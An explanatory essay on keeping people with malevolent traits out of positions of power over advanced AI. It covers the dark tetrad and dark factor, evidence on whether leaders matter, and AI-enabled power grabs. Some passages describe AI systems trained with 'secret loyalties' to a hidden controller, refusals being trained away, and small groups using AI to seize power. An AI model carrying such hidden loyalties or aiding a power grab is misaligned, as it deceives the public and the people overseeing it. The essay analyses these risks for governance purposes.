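# Keeping people with malevolent traits out of positions of power over AI

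## Where the concern came from and what it proposes

A small number of people decide how to train the most capable AI systems, who may use them and for what purposes. Some writers on AI governance hold that malevolence in these people is a danger to plan for, alongside the better-known danger that the technology itself goes wrong. Malevolence here means, roughly, a lasting tendency to place negative value, or none, on other people's well-being. Proposed remedies include personality measures, background checks, public education and rules that make a bad leader easier to remove. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann set out the idea in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), and later writing on the subject starts from that essay.

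### Who can shape an advanced AI system

The influence comes through a handful of posts, and what a holder can do without anyone's help differs a good deal from one to the next. Company charters and national laws vary, but the usual position is roughly as follows. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it.)

| Post | What the holder can do alone | Where the holder needs others |
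|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Set release dates and budgets, promote or sideline safety staff, hire and dismiss senior people | Staff have to carry out the orders, and the board can dismiss a chief executive |
| Board director | Question managers, read internal papers, raise an alarm | Nearly every decision takes a majority |
| Controlling shareholder | Vote directors in and out | Directors and managers have to turn a wish into an instruction |
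| Senior researcher | Choose training data, objectives and tests; slip in a flaw that colleagues may miss | Large training runs need computing time that someone else allots |
| Person with access to model weights | Copy the weights and pass them on | Running a large model takes a great deal of hardware |
| Minister or official | Steer how a state buys and uses AI, press a company for access, keep a programme secret | Legal authority, budgets and subordinates |
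| Rater whose judgements train a model | Give skewed judgements | One rater among many has little weight |

Formal rank is a poor guide to a person's power over AI. A director outranks an engineer but needs a majority of the board to act, while an engineer with access to a model's weights can copy them alone. The chief executive has the widest reach but works through other people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes one way around that check. An AI system with "secret loyalties" seems to serve the public, but its developers have trained it to advance the interests of whoever really controls it. A few technical people could in principle build such a system without the knowledge of the officials and customers who later rely on it.

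### Trait, standard deviation, correlation

Most of the evidence about character comes from personality psychology, where a trait means a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way across many situations. People have a trait to different degrees, as with height.

The standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, about 16 per cent lie more than one above it, and only about 2.3 per cent lie more than two above. Small differences between groups matter most at that far end. Suppose a second group has the same spread but an average half a standard deviation higher. About 6.7 per cent of its members pass the same mark, nearly three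 times as many. (Real questionnaire scores for unpleasant traits need not follow a bell curve, so these figures only illustrate the principle.)

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measures go together. To calculate it, you express each person's two scores in standard deviations from the average, multiply them, and average the products over everybody. At 0, the two measures have no straight-line relation. At 0.3, which is fairly strong for personality research, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first measure typically score about 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second, with many exceptions.

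Althaus and Baumann think that the malevolence of autocratic rulers correlates with the harm done under their rule, but they give two reasons why this might not show that malevolence caused the harm. Political collapse might both bring ruthless people to power and produce atrocities whoever is in charge. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm than in rulers who did good.

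### What Althaus and Baumann proposed

The essay appeared in April 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with limited time and money. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case futures, funded Althaus's share of the work. The two authors start with Hitler, Mao and Stalin, and argue that personality played a part in what those men did. They then ask what a similar person could do with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They call the evidence linking malevolent rulers to broad dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak".

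Nearly all of Althaus and Baumann's remedies require a way to identify malevolent people, so their list begins with research. They argue that existing scales partly measure the wrong thing. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common instruments, has 20 items in two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Researchers find many of their subjects in prisons, where impulsive people are easy to find. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who score high on the first group and low on the second, and who therefore have the patience to build a career. They want psychologists to develop concepts and scales that identify this combination.

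Althaus and Baumann next propose manipulation-proof measures of malevolence, which a capable person who wants to look harmless cannot easily game. A clever candidate can lie in questionnaires and interviews. Ratings by former associates might be harder to manipulate, as might brain imaging, though that is much further off. Plenty of people suspected that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, but a private suspicion is dangerous to voice and easy to dismiss as slander. Althaus and Baumann think that a test with wide public trust would turn such a suspicion into common knowledge, something that people know and know that others know. They compare the test's role in hiring to that of a security clearance.

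A test for malevolent traits could screen political leaders only if it were accurate, the public trusted it, and the norm of using it survived the kind of political breakdown in which dictators tend to rise. Althaus and Baumann also note that governments could misuse it to brand their opponents as psychopaths. The case for testing looks stronger when a company or ministry is filling a sensitive post, because it does not have to persuade an electorate. Althaus and Baumann think such measures would be valuable even if only a few organisations adopted them. But they expect resistance even there, because the research is hard and expensive, some employers profit from ruthless staff, and most people overrate their own ability to spot a bad character.

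The political proposals are more familiar. Althaus and Baumann want strong norms against highly malevolent leaders, including leaders whose ruthlessness would serve their own country or company. They favour less instability and polarisation, and more women in leadership, since men score higher on malevolent traits. They also want the public to know that the impulsive killers in news reports are easier to detect than other malevolent people. They concede that many others already work on much of this, and democracy and the separation of powers already offer some protection. They add in a footnote that if a state filled its offices by lot or by inheritance, malevolent people would be as common in power as in the population. Fierce competition for office may make them more common than that, while good selection could make them less common.

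Other proposals concern technologies that don't yet exist, such as whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain and reproducing its workings on a computer. If this became possible, the first people emulated could have great power over the economy and politics that followed, so Althaus and Baumann would screen them for malevolence before anyone else. They add that competition might bring malevolence back among later emulations even if the first ones had none.

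Althaus and Baumann apply the same reasoning to people whose feedback trains AI. In iterated distillation and amplification, one training scheme they cite, a person works through hard questions with the help of an AI model. Developers train a new model to imitate what the pair produced, the person works with the new model, and the cycle repeats. Whatever the person wants or tolerates can carry through to every later version. Althaus and Baumann therefore propose screening that person, or each member of the jury or parliament that fills the role. The case for screening is weaker when a developer spreads the work over many raters, because each has less influence. The two also want developers to avoid training environments that reward malevolent-looking behaviour in the AI itself, which screening people would not prevent.

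Genetic selection is the most contentious item. Althaus and Baumann summarise research suggesting that genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in adult personality. They argue that if parents or clinics one day select embryos for high intelligence, it would be important to select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies too, because very intelligent people are likely to gain outsized influence. They have in mind passing over embryos whose genetic scores for such traits are above, say, the 99th percentile, which would make extreme cases rarer but barely change the average. A shift of more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. People have committed atrocities in the name of breeding better humans, and a regime could select against independence and rebellion by labelling them "antisocial tendencies". Selecting for personality would probably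 be difficult in any case. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement as such, and they think it would be premature to advocate publicly for selection against malevolence. This is a little inconsistent with their suggestion that sperm banks could screen donors for these traits and show customers the results.

### What became of the idea

Follow-up came slowly. In 2023 and 2024, other contributors to the forum narrowed the question to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They considered the threat from spies and outside hackers as well as insiders, and drew up research questions. There was also a case for trying imperfect measures early, in organisations where mistakes would do little harm.

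The fullest successor is *What is malevolence?* (2024), by Althaus, Nguyen and Harris. Chi Nguyen began it in late 2020 with two research assistants, one of them Clare Diane Harris, and then moved on to other topics. Althaus resumed it in mid-2023, partly because he and his co-authors saw recent events as further evidence of how much influence malevolent people can have. Some of the three also trace their interest to dealings with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian people in the effective altruism movement. Such experience may well help them recognize these traits, but vivid cases are a poor guide to how common the traits are.

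Besides tests, Althaus, Nguyen and Harris suggest possible remedies such as prizes and legal funds for whistleblowers, investigative journalism about people who seem likely to gain great power, and background checks that become more intrusive as the stakes rise. They ask whether raters with malevolent traits could influence the models they help to train, and whether people's chatbot messages could be used to identify users who should lose access. They present these as open questions, and they knew of almost no published studies that examine malevolent traits in relation to long-term risks.

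Related research looks at ideology. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Its examples include the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, so it shares some cases with the explanation based on leaders' personalities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledged in 2020 that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more in history than leaders' personalities. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against such ideologies or for stable government.

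The ratings that 80,000 Hours gives to world problems roughly show how the idea has fared. An early list placed malevolent actors under "Potential highest priorities", a category for issues that might prove as pressing as the organisation's top problems but that it had not investigated enough to know. The EA Forum's topic page, *Risks from malevolent actors*, records a similar rating from 2022. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours' profile of the same name rated the problem "Sometimes recommended", with the explanation that the organisation knows of fewer high-impact openings here than on its top problems. This rating does not seem to be a judgement on the evidence, because the profile is still labelled "exploratory" and its summary of the argument has hardly changed since the early list, apart from small edits such as removing Mao from the examples.

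Meanwhile, in June 2025, 80,000 Hours added a related concern, AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of its list. These are scenarios in which a small group uses AI to seize power and perhaps keep it. The concern does not depend on anyone's personality, so it covers a well-meaning faction with too much power but not a cruel official with very little.

Very few people work on either power grabs or malevolence. In March 2026 80,000 Hours described work on power grabs as a completely new field with "only a handful of people". The organisation's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. 80,000 Hours gives no count for malevolence, but in September 2025 its archive held 13 items on the subject out of 383 on world problems. The EA Forum topic page gained three essays on malevolence itself in the year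 to November 2024; the other additions included a discussion of bioweapons and a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Psychologists have studied dark traits extensively, but much of their research draws on students, survey volunteers and prisoners, and very little on people who build or govern AI.

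## What malevolence means and what it does not

The definition of malevolence in *What is malevolence?* covers two attitudes. Some people disvalue the well-being of others and count their pain as a gain. Others place no value on other people's well-being and will cause pain whenever that is convenient. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris use one word for both attitudes because both make a person more likely to cause or allow harm. They admit that no one-sentence definition fully captures the subject.

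A rough formula makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a person ranks outcomes by

own well-being + *w* × another person's well-being

where *w* is the weight they give to the other person. At *w* = 1 they care about the other person as much as about themselves, and at *w* = 0 they don't care at all. Below zero, they would rather the other person fared badly. Most people probably have a high *w* for their children and a low but positive one for strangers. Malevolence is then, roughly, a *w* at or below zero towards a wide range of people and over many years. (Rage can push almost anyone's *w* below zero for an hour, but a passing state is not a trait.) Nobody can read *w* off a person directly, so psychologists ask about traits instead.

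### The dark tetrad

Althaus and Baumann build on the dark tetrad, four well-studied psychological traits. The sample items below come from questionnaires given to 1,676 adults through a German online panel for *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core* (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023). People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

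| Trait | Core | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | A cynical view of people, and a habit of using them for one's own plans | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of importance, entitlement, a need for admiration | "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" |
| Psychopathy | Little empathy or guilt, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour | "It's true that I can be mean to others" |
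| Sadism | Pleasure in causing or watching suffering | "Hurting people would be exciting" |

Four people with different malevolent traits might each wreck a colleague's career. The psychopath may hardly notice the colleague's distress. The Machiavellian notices it but thinks the gain justifies it. The narcissist thinks the colleague was disrespectful and deserved it, and the sadist enjoys it. Real people mix these motives, and the definitions of the traits also overlap. All four traits involve low empathy. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism both involve manipulation, and Machiavellianism and narcissism both involve a hunger for power.

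The "low empathy" of people with these traits is typically a lack of affective empathy, the involuntary sharing of another person's feelings. Cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone thinks and wants, is a separate skill, and Althaus and Baumann note that some psychopaths read other people extremely well. Narcissism has a grandiose form, which goes with boldness and high self-esteem, and a vulnerable form, which goes with envy and low self-esteem, though one person can move between them. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris think the grandiose form is more dangerous in the long run.

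Machiavellianism is the least clearly distinct of the four traits. Some psychologists think Machiavellians differ from psychopaths in planning ahead, but the most established questionnaire for the trait, the MACH-IV, does not measure planning, as Althaus, Nguyen and Harris point out. A high scorer may just be cynical and callous, which a psychopathy scale would also detect. Psychologists have since tried to separate the two traits better with newer scales. But findings about "Machiavellians" based on the older scale may be of very little use for understanding strategists, the people of interest here.

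### The dark factor and its critics

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. *The dark core of personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) explains this with a single underlying disposition called the dark factor, or D. D is a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with "beliefs that serve as justifications". According to *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality*, utility includes money and success as well as felt rewards such as power, pleasure or a sense of superiority. The justifying beliefs vary widely, and examples include the belief that the weak deserve what they get and the belief that everybody cheats.

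D resembles *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests. The usual method for D is a bifactor model, which treats each answer to a questionnaire as a sum:

answer = *a* × D + *b* × S + *e*

Here S is what is specific to one scale, such as the sadism scale, and *e* is everything else, including careless answers. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, measure how strongly the answer depends on D and on S. D and the S factors are uncorrelated by assumption. Software then searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

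Suppose every item loads 0.6 on D and 0.4 on the factor for its own scale. A sadism item and a narcissism item share only D, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them. Two sadism items also share the sadism factor, so their predicted correlation is 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. For any one item, D accounts for 36 per cent of the variation between people, the scale's own factor for 16 per cent, and *e* for the remaining 48. Leaving out *e*, D accounts for 36/52 of the variation, or about 69 per cent, and researchers use this share to describe how far a trait consists of D.

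Moshagen and colleagues report four studies with more than 2,500 people. D predicted a range of ethically questionable behaviour, including choices with real consequences for the participants, and it did not depend on any one item or scale. This is decent evidence that the scales share something that matters, but weaker evidence for a single cause. A general factor will emerge from almost any set of scales that all correlate positively, whatever the reason, and these scales may correlate just because some people are franker than others about their faults. Later studies cited by Horsten and colleagues found that D predicts how people's dark traits develop over time, which somewhat strengthens the case for a single cause.

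Horsten and colleagues also tested whether the dark tetrad is a good stand-in for D. They estimated D from 16 scales, which included greed, spitefulness and vengefulness, and then again from each of 63,002 smaller combinations. A typical set of four scales gave a D that correlated at 0.90 with the full version. The dark tetrad's correlation was 0.85, no better than that of the dark triad, which leaves out sadism. This was probably because the narcissism scale mostly measures admiration-seeking. With a scale that also covers hostility towards rivals, the correlation rose to 0.88. All these correlations are somewhat inflated, since the small sets and the full set share the same people's answers to some of the same questions. The ranking is more informative, and it suggests that the dark tetrad, though the most famous list of dark traits, is a slightly worse than average summary of what dark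 traits have in common.

D excludes the impulsive part of psychopathy and much of narcissism, including the conviction of one's own greatness. Because D reflects what many traits share, a person can also be extreme on one trait, such as sadism, but much less extreme on D. Nor does D include competence or patience, which determine how much damage a person can do. A weakness of the definition is that, if utility includes any felt reward, it is hard to imagine behaviour that would contradict the half about maximising utility. Even someone who pays to hurt an enemy would be maximising it.

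Some critics doubt that psychologists need D. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality in the workplace* describes two rival explanations. One is that the dark core is just the low end of honesty-humility, one of six broad traits in HEXACO, a standard model of personality. People high in honesty-humility are sincere, fair and modest. The other is that the dark core is low agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" traits, which runs from warm and cooperative to hostile and quarrelsome. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) cite a similar criticism by Hodson and colleagues, that what the dark triad traits share has little meaning beyond low honesty-humility. D's defenders replied on agreeableness in a 2020 paper, included in Horsten's (2023) doctoral thesis, with a title that describes agreeableness and the dark core as "functionally different constructs".

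Malevolence seems to differ from low agreeableness, at least in meaning. A disagreeable person may be stubborn, argumentative and tactless without wishing anyone ill. Low honesty-humility is closer to malevolence. It covers exploitation and greed well but seems to leave out cruelty for its own sake. If critics are right that malevolence is a new name for an existing trait, some of the measurement work that Althaus and Baumann called for has already been done. Their worry about ruthless people in power would still stand, because it does not depend on which questionnaire describes those people best.

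### Callous but not impulsive

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised combines two factors into a single score. One covers callous and manipulative traits, and the other covers impulsive and antisocial ones. An assessor gives each of the 20 items 0, 1 or 2 points, so the maximum is 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy in North America is 30. Someone with full marks on all eight items of the callous factor and zero on the rest would score 16. That is too low to be classified as a psychopath, even though this person lies easily, feels no guilt and exploits other people.

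Althaus and Baumann worry about malevolent people who are calm and patient. Impulsive people lose jobs, break laws and make enemies before they get near the top. Calm, callous people avoid these problems. They have strong reasons to hide what they are like, and may deliberately act as if they had the opposite personality. They also have no obvious reason to see a therapist and rarely end up in prison, so psychologists know less about them than about other malevolent people, even though they might matter most.

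This is a plausible inference about people whom hardly anyone has observed. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris list it as an open question how many people are highly callous but not impulsive, and they find some reassurance in the tendency of the two factors to go together. How reassuring this is depends on how strongly they correlate. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Of the people more than one standard deviation above average on the callous factor, about one in five would still be below average on the impulsive factor, compared with half if there were no correlation. The correlation therefore makes the worrying group smaller but still leaves many people in it. If the most dangerous people leave no trace, failing to find them is not evidence of whether they are rare or common.

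### What malevolence is easily confused with

Much harm comes from people who are not malevolent. A reckless developer who skips a safety test risks other people's lives, but may care about them and be horrified if something goes wrong. Often we can tell a reckless person from a malevolent one only afterwards, by whether they stop. A person can also be both, since dark traits, especially psychopathy, are associated with extreme risk-taking.

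Ordinary selfishness is a low but positive *w*. Nearly everyone puts their own interests well ahead of a stranger's, and Althaus, Nguyen and Harris accept that this makes almost everyone a little malevolent on a broad reading. The word is useful only for the far end of the scale. Ambition is distinct from both selfishness and malevolence, because wanting to run a company implies nothing about how someone values its staff or customers. But common definitions of Machiavellianism and narcissism include an obsession with power, wealth or fame, so ambitious people may score slightly higher on measures of these traits without any ill will.

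Spite, vengefulness and retributivism are more central to the subject. Spite is harming someone in a way that also harms oneself. On one item of the spitefulness scale, people report whether they would take a punch so that someone they dislike would get two. The trade is worth it only if their *w* for that person is below −0.5, meaning that they value the other person's pain more than half as much as they mind their own. A sadist need not suffer any harm and may simply watch others suffer. A vengeful person harms others in return for a perceived wrong, with or without harm to themselves. Their *w* may be normal until they believe someone has wronged them.

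Retributivism is the view that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself, even if it deters nobody. It is a moral position, not a personality trait, so a gentle person can hold it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts sadists, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may believe it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers". It adds that malevolence and fanaticism may not be clearly separable. A cruel person can find a doctrine that permits cruelty, and enforcing such a doctrine for years might make someone cruel.

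Althaus returned to fanaticism in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which describes a "fanatical triad" of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three to a high degree. The essay's hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" shares the hatred but holds his beliefs as probabilities, so he could change his mind. It also contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., whose convictions were as strong as anyone's but who stayed open to evidence, worked with people outside his own group and opposed violence.

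Fanaticism can lead to some of the same wishes as sadism. The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. The researchers counted those who agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, who separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain, and who thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all these conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The national samples were small, averaging about 180 people if these six countries were the only ones, and condemning an imaginary villain in a survey has no consequences. Still, so many people gave these answers that sadism is unlikely to explain most of them, and many probably think of such punishment as justice.

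Malevolence and ideological fanaticism also reinforce each other. Althaus and Baumann cite research finding that people with dark tetrad traits are more drawn to political extremism and to violence for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes many leaders of fanatical movements as "malignant narcissists", people who combine narcissism with antisocial behaviour, paranoia and sadism that doesn't trouble them. Researchers have seldom studied this combination outside political biography, so it is more a description of certain dictators than an established type.

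Some readers of these essays think that both explanations place too little blame on ordinary people. One, discussing *What is malevolence?*, argues that organisations of normal people do much of the evil in the world, because an organisation can make it seem normal and protect those who take part. The reply concedes that bad incentives and ideologies may matter more overall than personality. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged in the name of freedom and rational order. These objections suggest that an organisation could keep out every malevolent applicant and still do terrible things, though they don't show that character is irrelevant.

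### Four hard cases

Malevolent people can have sincere convictions. Before the Russian Revolution, Stalin repeatedly risked prison and exile for communism, when few people could have expected it to win. He also joined the Bolsheviks when their rivals, the Mensheviks, had more power. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris think genuine belief explains this more simply than opportunism. Once in power, Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and had their loved ones watch. The definition of malevolence clearly includes him, because a person can be devoted to humanity in the abstract and indifferent or worse to actual people. In AI hiring, a candidate's sincere wish to make the technology safe is therefore good news about their goals but only weak evidence about their character.

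**A communal narcissist who wants to save the world.** Communal narcissists base their grandiosity on how caring they are. One questionnaire item reads "I'm the most altruistic person I know", and many of them seem to believe it. In studies that Althaus, Nguyen and Harris cite, narcissists overclaimed even in private, when they had nobody to impress. The cult leader Amy Carlson usually believed that she was a deity called Mother God. At least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, she doubted this and said that she was just an ordinary human, which a fraud would be unlikely to do.

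Whether a communal narcissist counts as malevolent depends on how they respond when somebody else could do more good. A vain philanthropist who steps aside, even grudgingly, does value the people who need help, while one who sabotages the rival project values them much less than the applause. Most careers offer few clear tests of this kind, so it will be unclear whether many communal narcissists are malevolent.

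A kind person can serve a murderous ideology. Fanatical movements depend on followers who are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. A devoted father, generous to his neighbours, might schedule deportation trains because he believes the deportees are enemies of mankind. Read literally, the definition of malevolence fits him, since he disvalues the well-being of others and may have done so for years. But this applies to only one group, and it comes from a belief. If he lost that belief, he might be appalled at what he had done, as some former fanatics are. It seems more accurate to call him fanatical than malevolent. He would also do well on any fair personality test, so an organisation that relied on such tests would let him in.

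People may dislike a blunt manager who interrupts, gives harsh feedback and never asks about anyone's weekend, but none of this counts as malevolence. Malevolence would show in how she treats other people's interests when they conflict with her own, for example whether she takes the blame for her own mistakes or warns staff about a risk to their jobs. On a questionnaire, a frank manager might well agree that "I can be mean to others", while a manipulative one would know not to. Being liked can also mislead, because narcissists often make an excellent first impression.

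### Which traits matter most for AI

Callousness combined with self-control is the strongest candidate. A person with both can reach almost any post and ignore warnings that would trouble other people's consciences. Grandiose narcissism probably comes next among chief executives and ministers. A leader who is certain that nobody else can be trusted with the technology sees boards, regulators and critics as obstacles to saving the world. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris imagine the inner monologue of a narcissist who sincerely believes this.

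Which traits matter most depends on the position. An engineer who can copy a model's weights without help doesn't need charm or a long campaign for power, so vengefulness after a dismissal or a quarrel could be enough to make them dangerous. How much sadism matters depends on how much one worries about suffering. It may add little to the chance of human extinction, but a sadist with great power might create or prolong suffering that a merely callous ruler would have no reason to inflict.

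The dark tetrad may also not be the right list. Its four traits are on it partly because of how personality research developed, and nobody chose them with AI in mind. A person could have low levels of all four and still be spiteful or unforgiving, and an AI system that took on such preferences might be more inclined to fight than to bargain. In a race to build the most capable system, stubborn pride or a belief that nothing worthwhile comes without pain might do as much damage as psychopathy.

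Malevolence was always meant to include spite, which Althaus and Baumann list as a component of the dark factor in their original essay. Because dark traits correlate, few people are likely to be very spiteful but otherwise harmless, though even a few may be too many for a post where one person can do enormous damage. Pride and a taste for hardship, however, are not forms of malevolence. They may be dangerous in someone who controls advanced AI, but they are also common among people who finish difficult projects, so a screen that rejected everyone with them would turn away many of the people it was meant to protect.

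## Why malevolent control of advanced AI might be a risk of its own

Advanced AI could do great harm under any controller, so a separate worry about malevolent ones needs an argument of its own. Writers on the subject seldom spell it out in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Advanced AI could let a few people act without the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
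2. A leader's character changes what happens, especially when few others can stop the leader.
3. A malevolent person in control of advanced AI would probably do more harm than a careless one.
4. Work aimed at malevolence prevents some harm that ordinary AI governance would miss.

The argument also assumes that malevolent people sometimes reach such positions. History supports this, though how often it happens is harder to determine. A reader could accept that malevolent control is very dangerous and still think ordinary AI governance is the best defence against it.

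### Ruling without other people's help

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. A dictator who wants to arrest his critics needs police officers to find them, clerks to keep the files and soldiers who won't side with the crowd. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the critics. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

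Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because orders would no longer have to go to people who might refuse them. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey nobody else. Insiders could build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army or civil service later adopts. A small group could also keep for itself an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

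Automating a state would take far more than replacing a company's programmers with AI, because programming happens entirely on computers and controlling a city takes physical force. A plotter would need large numbers of capable robots, or weapons frightening enough that people obey anyway. AI systems might also refuse to help. If developers trained them to reject unlawful commands, including those from the developer's own chief executive, they might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. But someone who can retrain a model can train the refusal away. The premise looks plausible for AI much more advanced than today's, but how far it holds depends partly on who can alter such systems and who would notice.

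### Leaders who died in office

Thomas Carlyle thought that great men make history, and Tolstoy thought that leaders are little more than names we attach to events. Comparing good and bad periods can't show how much leaders matter, because events also affect who holds power. For example, voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when the economy grows fast.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, which trouble in the country might have caused, and some cases with too little data or with another death too close in time, leaving 57 deaths.

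For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Some change is normal, because growth jumps around. Call the standard deviation of yearly growth σ; in these countries it was about 6 percentage points. Chance alone then gives the difference between two five-year averages a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2σ²/5. If leaders matter, a change of leader adds 2θ², where θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to yearly growth. The ratio of the actual variance to the chance variance is therefore

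J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

J was 1.31, too high to attribute to chance, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer than it otherwise would be. The calculation assumes that a new leader's quality is unrelated to the old one's. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

The effect came from autocracies, where J was 1.62 and θ was about 2.1 points a year. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Autocrats mattered most where they ruled without political parties or a legislature. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as though each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

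This is good evidence that it matters who rules, but only indirect evidence about malevolence. "Quality" here means whatever in a leader affects growth, which could be competence, economic doctrine or a talent for picking advisers. Growth hardly changed on average after a death, so the successors were sometimes better and sometimes worse. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil wars and found none, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths could easily miss an effect. This is a serious gap in the evidence for an argument about atrocities.

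Jones and Olken found no leader effects in the poorest countries, possibly because weak states can't carry out what their rulers want. If that explanation is right, a ruler's personality matters most when nobody can say no and the government is able to carry out the ruler's orders. An obedient and capable AI workforce could create both conditions.

Later studies agree that some leaders make a difference but disagree about where. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) measured how closely outcomes followed changes of leader, then repeatedly shuffled the order in which the leaders had served to see how close a match chance alone would produce. They found that national leaders affected their economies, more so in autocracies, and that American governors affected crime and budgets but not general prosperity. They found little evidence that chief executives affected their firms' performance.

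That last result probably shouldn't reassure anyone about the heads of AI companies. A firm's profits depend heavily on its market and its rivals, but a chief executive who can't raise them could still decide to release a model that had failed its safety tests. Berry and Fowler's data would not show such a decision.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth. Few leaders had an effect that was statistically distinguishable from noise, and leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to be among them. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office, the most natural measure of that contribution, is almost useless. This should make us wary of striking individual cases such as China, where growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Forced collectivisation and the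 Cultural Revolution plausibly explain the difference, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of one man.

### The evidence from dictators

The case for focusing on malevolence in particular relies on biographies. Althaus and Baumann add Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Ceaușescu, Pol Pot and others to their three main examples, and say that all of them clearly showed elevated malevolent traits. As they recognise, hindsight can bias this evidence. A cold remark by the young Stalin seems ominous because we know what he did later, and biographers would not have recorded the same remark by someone who became an obscure official.

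In a fairer test, people would rate leaders' characters using only evidence from before they took power, with the names removed, and the sample would include autocrats who did little harm. Althaus and Baumann think a more rigorous analysis would be worthwhile but hard. They offer some contrasting cases, such as Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev, who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well. These cases make the theory less one-sided, but Althaus and Baumann already knew how each leader had governed when they chose them.

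One study they cite bears more directly on malevolence. Gallagher and Allen found in 2014 that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This is suggestive at most, because there have been few presidents and all of them faced Congress and the courts. Overall, there is decent evidence that leaders matter. It is plausible that malevolence is a large part of the reason, but the tests of that claim have been much weaker.

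### Ideology against personality

A common objection is that ideology and institutions explain atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann concede much of this. They argue that when the rule of law breaks down, people who shrink from murder and betrayal are at a disadvantage, so circumstances partly determine who comes to rule. They also acknowledge that power may corrupt people who were decent when they gained it, and they cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks.

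Their best reply is to compare Soviet leaders. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and took over the state he had built, yet they did far less harm. The doctrine left leaders a lot of room, which some used to make it worse, as with Stalinism, Maoism and North Korea's Juche. The comparison is imperfect because Stalin's successors had lived through his purges and had strong personal reasons to prevent another round.

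Althaus and Baumann also suspect that dark traits push people towards extremism more than the reverse, partly because personality changes less easily than belief. This argument is rather weak, because a violent upbringing could produce both the traits and the extremism. Their analogy with murder is more interesting. Psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, including cold, planned killings, so it would be odd if such traits played no part in killing on a larger scale.

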